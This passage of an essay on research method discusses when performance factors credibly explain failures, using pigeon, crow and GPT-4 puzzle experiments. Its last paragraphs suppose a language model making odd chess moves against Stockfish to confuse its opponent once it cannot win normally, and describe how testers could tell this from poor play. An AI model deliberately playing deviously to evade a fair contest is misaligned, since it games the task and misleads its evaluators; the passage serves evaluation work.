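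Nobody can rule out every performance factor, but scientists can't rule out every alternative to any other hypothesis either. A more useful question is whether a particular factor explains a particular failure. Four conditions make such an explanation credible:

- Researchers can measure the factor independently of the failure. If the only sign that a pigeon wasn't paying attention is that it chose the wrong picture, inattention explains nothing.
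- Changing the factor changes the result, as Bitterman's method requires.
- The change is selective, and researchers predicted it. Removing the factor should help on tests that involve it and make little difference on those that don't. Prediction matters because there are so many factors to choose from. If researchers try 20 irrelevant factors and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to matter.
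- The same standard applies to successes. Someone who blames a failure on the answer format should also ask whether the format could have produced a success.

An untested appeal to performance factors may be correct, but it should weaken the evidence from a failure only to the extent that there was already reason to expect a competent subject to fail. If a subject keeps failing after researchers have varied the most plausible factors, the claim of competence becomes steadily less likely, even though the failures never strictly disprove it.

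The explanation of the pigeons' early failures meets most of these conditions. Experimenters can count pecks and pictures directly, and changing both numbers made the birds succeed. The effect was also selective, because the trained pigeons, like monkeys, applied the rule to a new colour and a new shape but not to a pair of new shapes. The researchers came up with the idea that the number of pictures mattered after their first birds had failed, but they then tested it on new birds. However, training with 12 arrangements may have taught the birds the rule, just as practice may have taught the crows to follow a moving hand. The experiments therefore show that pigeons can learn a general matching rule, but not that the earlier birds already had one.

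The claim that GPT-4 failed the shuffled-alphabet puzzles because it had trouble counting is less well justified. A tester can measure counting separately, and letting the model run code did change the result. But trouble with counting can't explain the failures on digit puzzles with a moved blank. The unfamiliar position of the blank might explain those, but that is a second performance factor and needs its own test.

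An appeal to performance factors may be used to argue that an AI agent lacks a particular goal. For example, if a language model makes odd chess moves against Stockfish, it may be playing poorly rather than trying to confuse its opponent. To test this, a tester can count the odd moves under different conditions and offer the model a short list of good moves in the positions where it played oddly. If it now picks good moves, it had probably just played badly. If it keeps rejecting them, but only after a message that it can't win by normal play, poor play is a much weaker explanation.

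Replaying the same position 30 times would help less, because a weak player may repeat the same blunder and a devious one may vary its tricks.
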